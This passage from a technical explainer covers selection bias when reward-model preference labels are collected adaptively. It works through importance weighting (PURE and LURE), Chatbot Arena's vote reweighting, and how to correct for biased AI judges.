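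The calibration also holds for each possible record. A formal style that lost its only comparison has a posterior mean of one third. If a developer repeated the procedure with thousands of styles drawn from the prior, those that lost once and were never tested again would have an average true win rate of one third. Dropping a style under the rule gives no information about its win rate beyond the recorded results. The guarantee doesn't prevent the posterior mean from being too low for a particular style, as it is for the one whose true rate is 0.6.

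Calibration over the prior is useful for a reward model that will score many ordinary answers, because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. It is less useful when the developer cares about one kind of question, such as medicine doses, because opposite errors on other questions don't reduce the harm from a wrong dose.

The guarantee also depends on the prior resembling the real distribution of values. Plain maximum likelihood amounts to a flat prior that treats every value as equally plausible, however large, which no set of real preferences matches. Hauser and Toubia drew the true values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 100 and estimated them by least squares, so their bias of 4.21 doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. The posterior means from a Bayesian fit with that uniform distribution as its prior would have had an average error of zero.

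Statisticians have had the same disagreement about choosing what to infer after seeing the data. *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (Senn, 2013) discusses a 1994 paper by Philip Dawid on cases such as picking the best-yielding crop variety in a trial and then estimating its yield. Classical methods must adjust the estimate because the winner was probably lucky, whereas a Bayesian analysis needs no adjustment. Senn (2008) suggested that a hierarchical prior may partly resolve the paradox. For a reward model, this would mean learning the typical score and the spread of scores from all the options together, instead of fixing them in advance.

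An older version of this question concerns when to stop collecting data. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes the statistician Peter Armitage, who said at a 1959 meeting that posterior probabilities don't depend on the stopping rule, which he considered a flaw. If someone stops as soon as the data look bad enough for a hypothesis, he warned, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that."

Suppose a developer keeps asking judges about the same two answers until the 95% interval for the win rate excludes one half. If the judges are indifferent, the developer will eventually declare a winner anyway. A smooth prior gives exact indifference a probability of zero, so this failure does not affect its calibration. A developer who thinks exact ties are common should give them a positive prior probability.

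### The selector must use only what is on record

The q terms cancel only if, given the history, they don't depend on r. This condition fails when the selector uses information about people's preferences that the fit doesn't include.

Suppose answer A is either better, in which case judges prefer it 80% of the time, or worse, in which case they prefer it 20% of the time. The prior gives each case a probability of one half. A staff member who has read users' complaints sends the comparison to judges 90% of the time if A is worse, but 30% of the time if A is better. Being sent to judges is therefore evidence that A is worse. Before any judge responds, the probability that A is worse should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, but a fit that ignores selection leaves it at 50%.

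The same thing happens if the acquisition rule uses scores from an older reward model whose labels came from the same judges but are missing from the new fit. The developer can add those labels to the fit or remove the scores from the acquisition rule.

### Dropped answers and opening questions

If a fit leaves out answers the selector used, the selection terms no longer cancel, even if the selector itself followed the rules. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* for surveys and recommendation systems that adapt to each person's choices. When the fit includes the whole history, the selection terms are constants and cancel. When the opening answers are missing, the probability of the next question is a sum over all the opening answers that could have led to it. The probability of each of those answers depends on the person's preferences,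 so the sum contains r and doesn't cancel.

They tested this by simulating 10,000 people, each choosing among transport subscriptions in 16 menus. Every menu offered three plans and the option of buying none. The first two menus were random, and each later one showed the three plans the person would probably like best, based on their earlier choices. The researchers then estimated the average values with and without the first two menus. The table gives the average value of including public transport in a plan, and a constant that measures how much people like buying any plan.

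| Last menu in the fit | Transport, all menus | Transport, opening two dropped | Constant, all menus | Constant, opening two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.91 | −0.50 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.33 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 1.04 | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| True average among the simulated people | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.51 | −0.51 |

People who had chosen plans with public transport saw more of those plans later. A fit that omits their earlier choices treats this match between people and plans as a coincidence, so it greatly overestimates how much the average person likes public transport. The error shrinks as each person makes more choices, but the estimate was still noticeably wrong after 16 menus.

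The same omission affects part of the conjoint evidence. According to the technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, the ten-feature simulation used respondents' opening ratings of the features to choose questions but left them out of the estimates. Danaf and colleagues cite this as an example of inconsistent estimation. The omission can't explain all the bias, though, because the simulations with an average bias of 4.21 included the opening ratings in the estimates. Their remaining bias is the bias at fixed values, which keeping all the data doesn't remove in a small sample. Danaf and colleagues claim only that a full history makes the estimates consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as the sample grows.

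How much dropping early answers harms a reward model probably depends on how many of its parameters belong to individual judges. If all judges share one set of parameters, losing the first 20 labels out of several thousand should matter little. A model that fits separate parameters for each judge, from perhaps a dozen answers each, is much closer to the simulated menus.

Dropping answers because of their content is worse, and annotation teams often have reasons to do it. Suppose two judges label each comparison and the developer discards any on which they disagree. If each judge independently prefers A 73% of the time, both choose A in 53% of cases and both choose B in 7%. A therefore wins 88% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted score difference doubles from 1 to 2. Uncertainty sampling makes this filter more damaging because it selects close comparisons, on which judges disagree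 most often.

When the full record is too large to fit a model to, Danaf and colleagues suggest using complete histories from some people rather than partial histories from everyone. They also warn against splitting an adaptive survey by topic. If a survey alternates between urban and suburban trips and adapts to answers about both, separate models for each kind of trip will give inconsistent estimates. A developer who wants a reward model only for coding questions should therefore be careful about extracting the coding labels from a log in which answers on other topics influenced which queries were chosen.

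The opening questions need the same care, because they are chosen before any answers are recorded. Danaf and colleagues describe a transport survey that shows car options only to people who have said they are willing to buy a car. If the analyst leaves out that preliminary answer, the choice of questions carries unrecorded information about preferences. Something similar happens if judges pick their own topics before the adaptive rule takes over. Drawing the opening comparisons at random and keeping the judges' answers to them solves this problem. The candidate options can also carry information about preferences, and Danaf and colleagues' proof assumes that the set of candidates doesn't depend on the person's preferences. That assumption may fail if the candidates are answers from a language model trained partly on the same judges' earlier choices. The candidates must come from a source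 that those judges' preferences did not influence, or the fit must include the earlier choices.

### Judges who react to being asked

The derivation assumes that P(y | x, r) is the same whether a judge meets a comparison in a random list or after 50 difficult ones, but people may not behave that way. An earlier conjoint study, which Hauser and Toubia discuss, suggested that respondents spread their ratings over the whole scale even when the software has chosen products of nearly equal value. This would exaggerate small differences, in addition to the winner's curse. In the laptop-bag data, Hauser and Toubia estimated that response error was 16% larger on adaptive questions than on fixed ones.

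The effect on choices is less clear. Hauser and Toubia cite research suggesting that people take longer over closely balanced options and make fewer errors, whereas Danaf and colleagues note that adaptive surveys can produce harder questions and tire respondents. Either reaction would break the assumption. Suppose a fresh judge picks the better answer 73% of the time, but only 60% of the time after a long run of near-ties. From the late choices, the fit would estimate a score difference of 0.41 instead of 1, understating the difference in quality.

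Developers can measure this by inserting the same few comparisons at different points in the queue. If the results drift, developers can add a term for the judge's position in the queue to the answer model, or mix easier comparisons into each batch.

### A wrong answer model or an approximate posterior

Ignoring selection is safe only if the P terms are right, which they aren't when the reward model is misspecified. MacKay defended ignoring selection in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, but acknowledged that his criteria all assume a correct set of hypotheses and that this may be their main weakness. Danaf and colleagues likewise assume a correct model of how people choose. When the model is clearly wrong, the main alternative is importance weighting.

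The posterior also has to be accurate. Bradley-Terry has no simple exact posterior, so developers approximate it, often with a small committee of models or a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameters. The q terms still cancel from the formula, but the posterior is calibrated over the prior only as far as the approximation is accurate. Errors in the approximation matter more under adaptive selection, because the developer also uses the approximate uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label.

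A developer can test the approximation before paying any judges. They draw a reward from the prior, simulate answers from it, run the whole selection loop, and check whether the 90% intervals contain the true scores. Over several hundred repetitions, about 90% of the intervals should contain them. A much lower figure means the fitting method is overconfident even when every assumption about the judges holds. The test can't replace a random audit set, because it doesn't check whether real judges match the prior or the answer model.

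Hauser and Toubia's test with fresh response errors suggests another safeguard, which is to collect new answers to the selected comparisons. This requires a second set of labels, but the new errors can't produce a winner's curse because they had no part in choosing the questions. If the selector adapted to individual judges, the model fitted to the new answers should also include parameters for each judge. When Hauser and Toubia redrew only the response errors, the upward bias disappeared, but the underestimate from pooling different respondents remained at about 42%.

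## Recording selection probabilities and reweighting the data

A developer can safely ignore how an algorithm chose the comparisons only if the reward model has the right form. If it might not, the developer can multiply the loss on each labelled comparison by an importance weight. Weighting doesn't require a correct model of the judges, but the developer has to record during collection how likely the algorithm was to choose each comparison.

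In the length example, 90% of deployed comparisons come from open-ended questions, but the selector drew half of its 400 labels from each type. An open-ended label therefore gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and a yes-or-no label gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Judges preferred the longer answer in 140 of the 200 open-ended comparisons and 60 of the 200 yes-or-no ones. The weighted win rate is (140 × 1.8 + 60 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.66, the same as in representative data.

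The correction costs precision. A common approximation, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised, puts the effective number of labels at

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the effective sample size is 400² / (200 × 1.8² + 200 × 0.2²), or about 244. The yes-or-no labels used half the labeling budget but contribute only a tenth of the total weight. The standard error of the win rate is about 0.030, whereas 400 random labels would give 0.024. Ordinary fitting software may still report 0.024, because it treats the weights as counts of labels. The developer needs a "sandwich" standard error, which uses the actual spread of the weighted errors. For this crude model, weighting corrects the bias from active selection, but random sampling would have given a more precise estimate.

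### What to log at each query

For every query, the developer should log the comparison the rule chose, its probability of being chosen, the pool size and the query's position in the sequence. The probability must be the one that applied at that draw, given everything already labelled. Judges often receive comparisons in batches, and the probabilities change within a batch even though the scores don't. If the first draw had a 0.5 chance of taking comparison A and a 0.05 chance of taking B, then once A is gone, B's chance is 0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.1.

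Logging selection probabilities at the time of selection is much easier than reconstructing them later. The scores come from a reward model that the developer refits every round, so recovering a probability requires the saved model from that round, the exact pool and the scoring code. Without the probabilities, the developer has to estimate how the sample differs from the pool. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the correction is exact for methods that choose at random with known probabilities.

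The log should also include comparisons that judges skipped. If judges tend to skip medical questions, the chance of getting a label on one is its selection probability multiplied by the unknown chance that a judge answers it, so a weight based on the selection probability alone will be wrong.

Reweighting cannot correct the bias from a rule that always selects the top-scoring comparisons. Two pools can have the same top-scoring comparisons, and the same judges' answers to them, but differ in how judges would answer the rest. The rule produces the same log for both pools, so any formula applied to the log gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be wrong for at least one. The developer can avoid this by mixing in uniform random draws or by selecting with a softmax over the scores.

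### Comparisons that arrive one at a time

The simplest case is a stream. A chatbot might occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better, so its developer has to decide on the spot whether each comparison is worth asking about. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proposed giving comparison number t a probability p_t, based on the comparison and all earlier answers. The algorithm then flips a coin with that probability. If it comes up heads, the judge answers and the label gets a weight of 1 / p_t. After T arrivals, the estimated loss of any candidate model is

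(1/T) × (sum of loss / p_t over the labelled comparisons).

A comparison with p_t = 0.25 contributes four times its loss a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution equals its loss. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any model and any selection rule that gives every comparison a nonzero probability.

Estimates that are right on average can still be far off if the weights are very large. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every p_t is at least some minimum p_min, the estimates converge to the true losses for all the candidate models at once, so the learner eventually finds the best one even if none is correct. Their worst-case bound on the number of examples needed is 2 / p_min² times the number for ordinary learning. With p_min = 0.1, that factor is 200, though this is an upper limit rather than a typical value.

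They also propose an algorithm for setting the probabilities. It keeps every candidate model whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest, and sets p_t to the largest difference in loss between any two of them, over both possible answers. The losses must lie between 0 and 1, so a developer using the Bradley-Terry loss has to cap and rescale it.

This rule favours the medicine-dose questions that the earlier committee passed over when it selected by the spread in probability. It does so because it depends on how large the loss from a surprising judgement would be, as well as how likely one is. The members gave the longer dose answer between 0.96 and 0.98, so if a judge picks the shorter one, their losses range from −ln 0.04 to −ln 0.02, a difference of 0.69. For the ordinary question, where they gave between 0.83 and 0.88, the difference is 0.35. If the developer divides losses by 4 to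 keep them below 1, the rule selects a dose question 17% of the time and an ordinary one 9% of the time. Since doses make up 2% of comparisons, it would select one dose question in roughly every 290 arrivals.

With this rule, the guarantee holds even if some probabilities fall to zero. A probability is zero only when all the surviving models would have the same loss as each other for any answer the judge might give, so the label couldn't help to choose between them. The proof covers the complete set of surviving models, and a committee of three is only a rough substitute for it.

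The number of labels saved depends on how predictable judges are. Under favourable conditions, the number of labels requested after T examples have arrived grows roughly as the lowest achievable loss times T, plus a term of order √T. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that no active method can avoid the first term. Human preferences are noisy, so even the best reward model has a substantial loss, which limits how many labels any such method can save.

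### Drawing from a finite pool

Preference developers usually start with a pool and don't ask about the same comparison twice. Plain inverse weights then give the wrong answer. Suppose a pool has five comparisons, on which a fixed reward model has the following losses:

| Comparison | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of being drawn first | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

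The average loss over the pool of five comparisons is 1.0. The plain weight is 1 / (Nq), where N is the number of comparisons in the pool and q is the probability of drawing the chosen one. The weighted loss of the first draw averages exactly 1.0. But if A is drawn first, the second draw can only reach the other four, and its weighted loss averages (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 5 = 0.6. The missing 0.4 is A's contribution to the pool average, 2.0 / 5. Averaged over all possible first draws, the plain weighted estimate from two draws is about 0.85. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shortfall unless the pool is much larger than the sample.

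Farquhar and colleagues fix this by adding back the part that is already known. If L_m is the loss on the m-th comparison drawn and q_m its probability, they define

a_m = L_m / (N q_m) + (L_1 + … + L_{m−1}) / N.

The first term estimates the contribution of the comparisons still unlabelled, and the second is the exact contribution of those already labelled. The expected value of each a_m is therefore the pool loss, whichever comparisons were drawn earlier. In the example, a_2 averages 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Their "plain unbiased risk estimator", PURE, is the average of the a_m.

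PURE has an odd side effect. Comparisons labelled early appear again in the second term of every later a_m, so they count for more, even when the developer draws at random. With five comparisons and two random draws, PURE gives the first a weight of 1.2 and the second 0.8. The levelled estimator, LURE, combines the same a_m in different proportions to remove this effect. For M labels in total, it gives the m-th a weight of

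v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1),

and the estimate is the sum of v_m L_m, divided by M.

If the two draws are A, with probability 0.5, and then B, with probability 0.1, the LURE weights are

v_1 = 1 + (3/4) × (1 / (5 × 0.5) − 1) = 0.55,

v_2 = 1 + (3/3) × (1 / (4 × 0.1) − 1) = 2.5.

| Draw | Probability | Plain inverse weight | PURE weight | LURE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
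| First, active | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Second, active | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| First, random | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second, random | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A gets a small weight because it was drawn with probability 0.5, much higher than the 0.2 it would have under random sampling. B gets a large weight because it was drawn with probability 0.1, well below the 0.25 it would have in a random second draw. The LURE estimate is (0.55 × 2.0 + 2.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.175, compared with an unweighted average of 1.25 and a true value of 1.0. LURE is guaranteed to be correct only on average over repeated draws. The two weights add up to 3.05 instead of 2 because each has an expected value of 1 but their total isn't fixed. This makes no difference when fitting a reward model without a penalty on its parameters, since multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which parameters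 minimize the loss.

LURE weights depend on M, so they change when the developer buys more labels. In this example, a third label would change the first two weights to 0.7 and 2.0. Once the whole pool is labeled, every weight is 1. Because the weights change, the developer should store the probabilities and recompute the weights before each fit. Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE has lower variance than PURE under a mild condition and recommend always preferring it.

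These weights match the labelled sample to the pool. If the developer knows that the pool has the wrong mix, they can multiply each weight by a second factor. For example, if yes-or-no questions make up 10% of the pool but 40% of deployment, a yes-or-no label gets an extra factor of 4 and an open-ended one gets 0.6 / 0.9, or 0.67. The selection log doesn't contain these factors, so they must come from data on real use.

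### How random the selection has to be

The weighted estimate is unbiased even if some comparisons have only a tiny chance of being selected, but it may then be nearly useless. For example, a developer might have a pool of 10,000 comparisons, a budget of 400 labels and a rule that picks at random a fifth of the time and otherwise picks the top-scoring comparison. At each step, the top-scoring comparison has a selection probability of just over 0.8 and every other has 0.00002. LURE then gives the 320 or so top-scoring picks weights between 0 and 0.04, and the 80 or so random picks weights of nearly 5. The effective number of labels is about 83. The actively chosen labels have almost no effect on the weighted fit, so the developer could have got much the same result by buying 80 random labels.

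Softmax selection wastes fewer labels if its probabilities are not too uneven. With uncertainty between 0 and 1 bits as the score and β = 1, the most likely comparison has at most e ≈ 2.7 times the probability of the least likely. The weights then differ by about the same factor, and the effective number of labels is at least roughly 79% of the actual number for any pool. At β = 10 the probabilities can differ by a factor of 22,000, and the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. Weighting reduces the effective number of labels more when selection concentrates on high-scoring comparisons, so the developer should decide whether to weight before choosing β.

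Kish's approximation can overstate the variance of the weighted estimate when the selection probabilities rise with the losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chance of drawing each comparison is proportional to its loss, PURE and LURE both equal the pool loss exactly, after any number of draws. In the pool of five, that rule would draw A with probability 2.0 / 5 = 0.4, and A's weighted loss would be 2.0 / (5 × 0.4) = 1.0, which is the pool loss. Nobody can follow this rule, because the losses depend on answers that the judges haven't given yet. But the result explains why a good acquisition rule can make the weighted estimate less variable than the unweighted one.

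### Whether weights improve the trained model

Farquhar and colleagues tested both estimators as training objectives, and the results depended on the model. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to curved data, choosing points with a rule that oversampled unusual ones. Training with either set of weights gave a lower loss on the whole population than unweighted training, and the weighted loss was nearly optimal even with only a few labels.

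They then trained a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using a version of MNIST with uneven classes and some wrong labels. They chose which images to label using a randomised form of expected information gain. Weighting removed the bias in the estimated loss, and the variance was similar to or lower than without weighting. Yet the network trained on the weighted loss had slightly worse test loss and accuracy than the one trained without weighting. Weighting also gave no improvement or slightly worse results in three variations of the experiment, which used images of clothing, a different approximation to the Bayesian network, and evenly balanced digits.

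Farquhar and colleagues explain that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training labels better than it fits new data, which makes its training loss too low, whereas active selection makes it too high. If the true loss is 0.50, overfitting might lower the measured loss by 0.10 and selection might raise it by 0.10, so the measured loss would be accurate by accident. Removing only the selection bias would then make the objective worse. When they measured both effects, the overfitting bias was small next to the selection bias for the straight line. For the digits, the two were about the same size and had opposite signs, and for the clothing images the overfitting bias was much larger.

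Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using networks that adjust their own depth to the amount of data. Their companion paper, *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), had found that these networks tend to overfit less than a standard alternative. If cancellation explained the earlier result, weights should help a network that barely overfits. Murray and colleagues repeated each experiment 40 times on nine regression datasets. LURE again removed the bias in the estimated loss, but training with it did not affect test performance.

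They propose that reweighting reduces the bias, but that uneven weights make the fitted parameters more variable, which in a flexible network cancels the gain. They also argue that overfitting shows up as variance, which always adds to the total error and so can't offset a bias. This objection has some merit, because training depends on how the objective changes with the parameters, and an objective whose overall level is right can still lead to bad parameters.

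However, Murray and colleagues' test of the cancellation account is weaker than it looks. They state in their introduction that selection bias was larger than overfitting bias in these networks, but report the reverse in their results section for the datasets they plot. If the results section is right, Farquhar and colleagues' account also predicts that weighting would do nothing. Both papers report that weights did not help flexible networks, but neither establishes why.

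A third explanation is that the weights stop affecting the fit. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton trained networks with weights as uneven as 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but it faded until, for most ratios, the result was indistinguishable from unweighted training. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this pattern theoretically, showing that it arises when the network can separate its training data perfectly.

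Weights matter when the model has to accept a worse fit on one comparison to get a better fit on another. Once a network gives the judge's actual choice a probability of 0.999 on every comparison, each loss is about 0.001. Weights of 1.8 and 0.2 change two such losses to 0.0018 and 0.0002, but the network already fits both comparisons well, so it has no trade-off to make between them.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, whereas dropout, another common defence against overfitting, did not. This is awkward for the developer, because the weights' influence then depends on the size of a penalty that has no obvious connection to sampling.

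### Linear reward heads and fully trained networks

Weighting helped in linear regression, but whether it helps a reward model with a linear head on frozen features depends on the number of labels relative to the number of features. Language models often represent text with several thousand features. If a head has 4,096 features and the developer has 400 labels, some setting of the parameters will generally reproduce every judge's choice, including the mistakes, and the effect of the weighting will fade with training, as it does in a deep network. With 20,000 labels and 100 features, the head can't fit every comparison, so the weights determine which ones it fits well.

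So weighting makes most sense for a linear head when the labels far outnumber the features, or after the developer has cut the number of features. Between these extremes the L2 penalty matters, and the developer should tune it separately for the weighted and unweighted fits. Farquhar and colleagues also expect weighting to have a larger effect on very unbalanced data, because an unweighted fit gives too much influence to the unusual comparisons that the selection rule favours.

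The evidence gives little reason to expect reweighting to improve a network trained throughout. Stopping training early preserves more of the data weights' influence, but these studies don't show that it produces a better reward model. Farquhar and colleagues and Murray and colleagues ran their experiments on images and small regression tables, and preferences are noisier than most of that data. The sensible approach is to fit the model with and without the weights and compare the results on a random audit set. A difference as small as the one on the digit images would be hard to detect with 400 audit comparisons, but the choice would then hardly matter.

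### Weighting an evaluation

Weighting is much easier to justify when the developer only wants to evaluate a finished model. Parameters fixed before the test labels were collected can't overfit them, so there is no overfitting bias for the selection bias to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that using LURE for evaluation has little downside and will usually help. The test labels must be new, because weighting doesn't correct the overly optimistic results of testing a model on its own training data.

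*Active Testing* (2021) develops the idea into a method and derives acquisition rules for choosing test cases instead of training cases. It reports much more precise estimates of test loss and accuracy from fewer labels.

A developer can use a simple version of this reweighting to strengthen a random audit. A random audit of 400 comparisons contains about eight medicine-dose questions, or 2%. Suppose the developer draws 40 dose questions and 360 others instead. The dose labels then get a weight of 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, and the others get about 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09. The effective number of labels for overall averages falls only from 400 to 373, while the standard error of the favourite's win rate on dose questions falls from about 0.15 to 0.07. The developer has to know about the region beforehand to do this.

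Choosing test cases by the reward model's own uncertainty is riskier. In the earlier pool of eight, the dose question had an uncertainty of 0.19 bits, and a typical comparison might have 0.8. If the selection probability is proportional to uncertainty, dose questions are drawn about a quarter as often as under random sampling. An audit of 400 would contain about two, and around one audit in seven would contain none. Each one drawn would have a weight of about 4 and an average loss of 2.9, so it would contribute as much as dozens of ordinary comparisons. The weighted estimate would be right on average over many audits, but the estimate from any single audit would usually be too low or too high. Using probabilities from a separately trained model would help if that model doesn't have the same blind spot, and mixing in uniform draws limits the largest weights.

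### Chatbot Arena's weights

The best-known use of weighting on adaptively sampled preferences is the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the ranking method and reports about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The site chooses which two models compete, and its designers wanted to collect more votes on the pairs where they would be most useful.

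Their rule makes a pair's probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink its confidence interval,

√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has. If two pairs have equal variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

Chiang and colleagues then use the probabilities to reweight the votes in both of their estimates. For the win rate of each pair, they weight each vote by 1 / P_t, where P_t is the pair's probability at that moment, as in the stream case. The finite-pool problem doesn't arise because the site can show the same pair any number of times. For the Bradley-Terry scores, they weight each vote's loss by the inverse of its pair's probability. Because they don't assume that the Bradley-Terry rule is exactly right, they use these weights to make the scores match a definite target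 in which every pair counts equally, and they use sandwich standard errors.

In a simulation based on real votes, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates to a given precision, while the adaptive rule needed 4,400. For the Bradley-Terry scores, which determine the ranking, the adaptive rule needed only 5% fewer votes (16,400 instead of 17,200). The simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the experiment measured precision but couldn't test how well the weights correct for a wrong model.

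The site, now called Arena, has since changed its sampling. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a model's probability of being sampled rose with its score and with the uncertainty about that score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, states that public models are typically sampled uniformly, with new or leading models sampled more often. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes weighting votes in inverse proportion to how often their kind of battle appears, and reports that this widens the confidence intervals and produces more ties. This method uses observed frequencies instead of logged probabilities. That should make little difference for pairs with thousands of votes, but when a pair has few votes, its noisy result gets a large weight.

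Reweighting can give unbiased estimates of a target in which all pairs count equally only if every pair has some chance of being sampled. Arena retires older models, so a retired model is never compared with one added later. Reweighting cannot supply the missing comparison, so their relative positions depend on the Bradley-Terry rule holding across the models that both were compared with. Arena's claim that, because of the reweighting, scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities is therefore too strong.

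The weights also correct only for the site's own choices. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly enthusiasts and researchers, whose requests may differ from those in workplaces or specialised fields. The site has no selection probability for who visits or what they ask, so its log cannot be used to correct for any such difference.

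## Using AI judges to label the selected comparisons

Developers can replace some or all of their human judges with an AI judge, a language model that reads two answers and labels the better one. This makes labels much cheaper, but the judge's preferences differ systematically from people's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour longer answers, answers from models similar to themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Active selection can make such biases more harmful because it changes the mix of comparisons the judge labels.

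### Errors that cancel until selection changes the mix

Suppose people choose the longer answer 70% of the time, on coding and advice questions alike. An AI judge chooses it 80% of the time on coding questions and 60% of the time on advice questions, so its errors are +0.1 and −0.1. In a representative sample, which is half coding and half advice, the errors cancel and the judge also chooses the longer answer 70% of the time. A reward model that only uses which answer is longer then learns a weight of w = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, from the judge's labels, the same as it would from people's labels.

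If the selection rule draws 80% of the comparisons from coding, the average error is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the judge chooses the longer answer 76% of the time and w rises to 1.15. Because AI labels are cheap, the developer can collect thousands and become very confident in the wrong value.

In the earlier length examples, selection caused bias because people's preferences varied with the type of question and the reward model couldn't represent this. Here the model can represent people's preferences perfectly with a single w, but it can't represent the judge's with any single w, so fitting it to the judge's labels makes the result depend on the mix again.

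Du and colleagues give a general formula. Let δ be the judge's probability of choosing the first answer minus people's probability, and let X be the difference between the two answers' features. The reference distribution is the mix on which the developer checked the judge, and ω is how many times more common a comparison is in the selected sample than in that mix. Then

b_selected = b_reference + average over the reference distribution of (ω − 1) × δ × X,

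where each b is the average of δ × X over its own distribution. If the longer answer always comes first, X is 1 for every comparison in the example and b_reference is 0. Coding questions have ω = 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and advice questions have ω = 0.4, so the last term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−0.1) = 0.06. A reward model fitted to the judge's labels recovers people's preferences only if b_selected is zero, however many labels the developer collects.

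A judge calibrated in advance can still be biased on the selected comparisons. Suppose it gives the first answer a 70% chance in every comparison, while people choose that answer 60% of the time on coding and 80% on advice. The judge is calibrated on an even mix of the two, where people choose the first answer 70% of the time. If the selected sample is 80% coding and 20% advice, people choose it 64% of the time, so the judge's estimate is 6 percentage points too high.

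A developer who has logged the selection probabilities can reweight the AI labels to the original mix, which makes the errors cancel again. Reweighting doesn't help if the errors didn't cancel in the original mix. For example, a judge that chose the longer answer 80% of the time on both types of comparison would give the same wrong result for any mix.

### Choosing comparisons that separate people from the judge

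Du and colleagues propose modelling the judge's bias and choosing comparisons that distinguish it from people's preferences. They call the method Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design, or NAOD, and it assumes that

P(people choose the first answer) = logistic(X · θ),

P(judge chooses the first answer) = logistic(X · θ + W · a).

Here θ is the reward, W is a set of features that describe where the judge deviates from people, and a measures how strongly it deviates. The developer fits θ and a together, using many AI labels and a smaller sample of human labels.

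Some AI labels don't help a developer learn what people prefer, even though they seem to. Suppose X is how much longer the first answer is than the second, in hundreds of words, and the judge has a constant bias towards the first answer, so W = 1. If the first answer is 300 words longer in every selected comparison, the developer can't tell from any number of these labels whether the judge chooses it because people like long answers or because it comes first.

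NAOD measures the information that remains after allowing for the judge's bias:

effective information = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ.

A is the information that the labels would give about θ if the developer already knew a, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap. Suppose people are indifferent to length, and the judge chooses the first answer 60% of the time because of its position. Each label has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If every first answer is 300 words longer, A = 0.24 × 3² = 2.16 per label, C = 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 and D = 0.24, so the effective information is 2.16 − 0.72² / 0.24 = 0. If the first answer is instead 100 words shorter in half of the comparisons, A falls to 1.2 but the effective information rises to 0.96. Ordinary optimal design is based only on A, so it would select the first set even though its effective information is zero.

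NAOD also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the behaviour of a system trained on it. Du and colleagues tested the method in a simulation like this example, with length differences of 3, 2 and −1. They multiplied the loss in the resulting system's performance by the number of AI labels, to make results comparable across sample sizes. With 240 human and 240 AI labels, this scaled loss averaged 0.43 for NAOD, 0.53 for random selection and 1.16 for a design that aimed to collect as much information as possible but ignored the overlap.

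The method depends on having the right W. In a related simulation, leaving the judge's bias out of the model raised the scaled loss from 0.70 to 27.6. Making W flexible enough to explain any pattern in the judge's labels raised the loss from 0.70 to 4.0, because the AI labels then carried no information about people.

Developers have to learn W from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. Du and colleagues found that using too few of these comparisons can reverse which design does better. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 AI labels, NAOD did worse than the design that ignored the overlap when W came from 240 or 480 earlier comparisons. The two designs did about equally well with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD did better with 1,920.

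### The Chatbot Arena test

Du and colleagues then tested NAOD on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons, using visitors' votes and archived labels from 17 AI judges. They combined budgets of 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 AI labels, for a total of 15 settings, and ran each setting on 15 random splits of the data. Every selection rule in the table used the same joint model of people and the judge, so only the choice of comparisons differed.

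The main measure was proxy policy regret, which is how much worse a system would do by following the fitted reward instead of a reference reward. The researchers fitted the reference reward model to a separate set of human votes.

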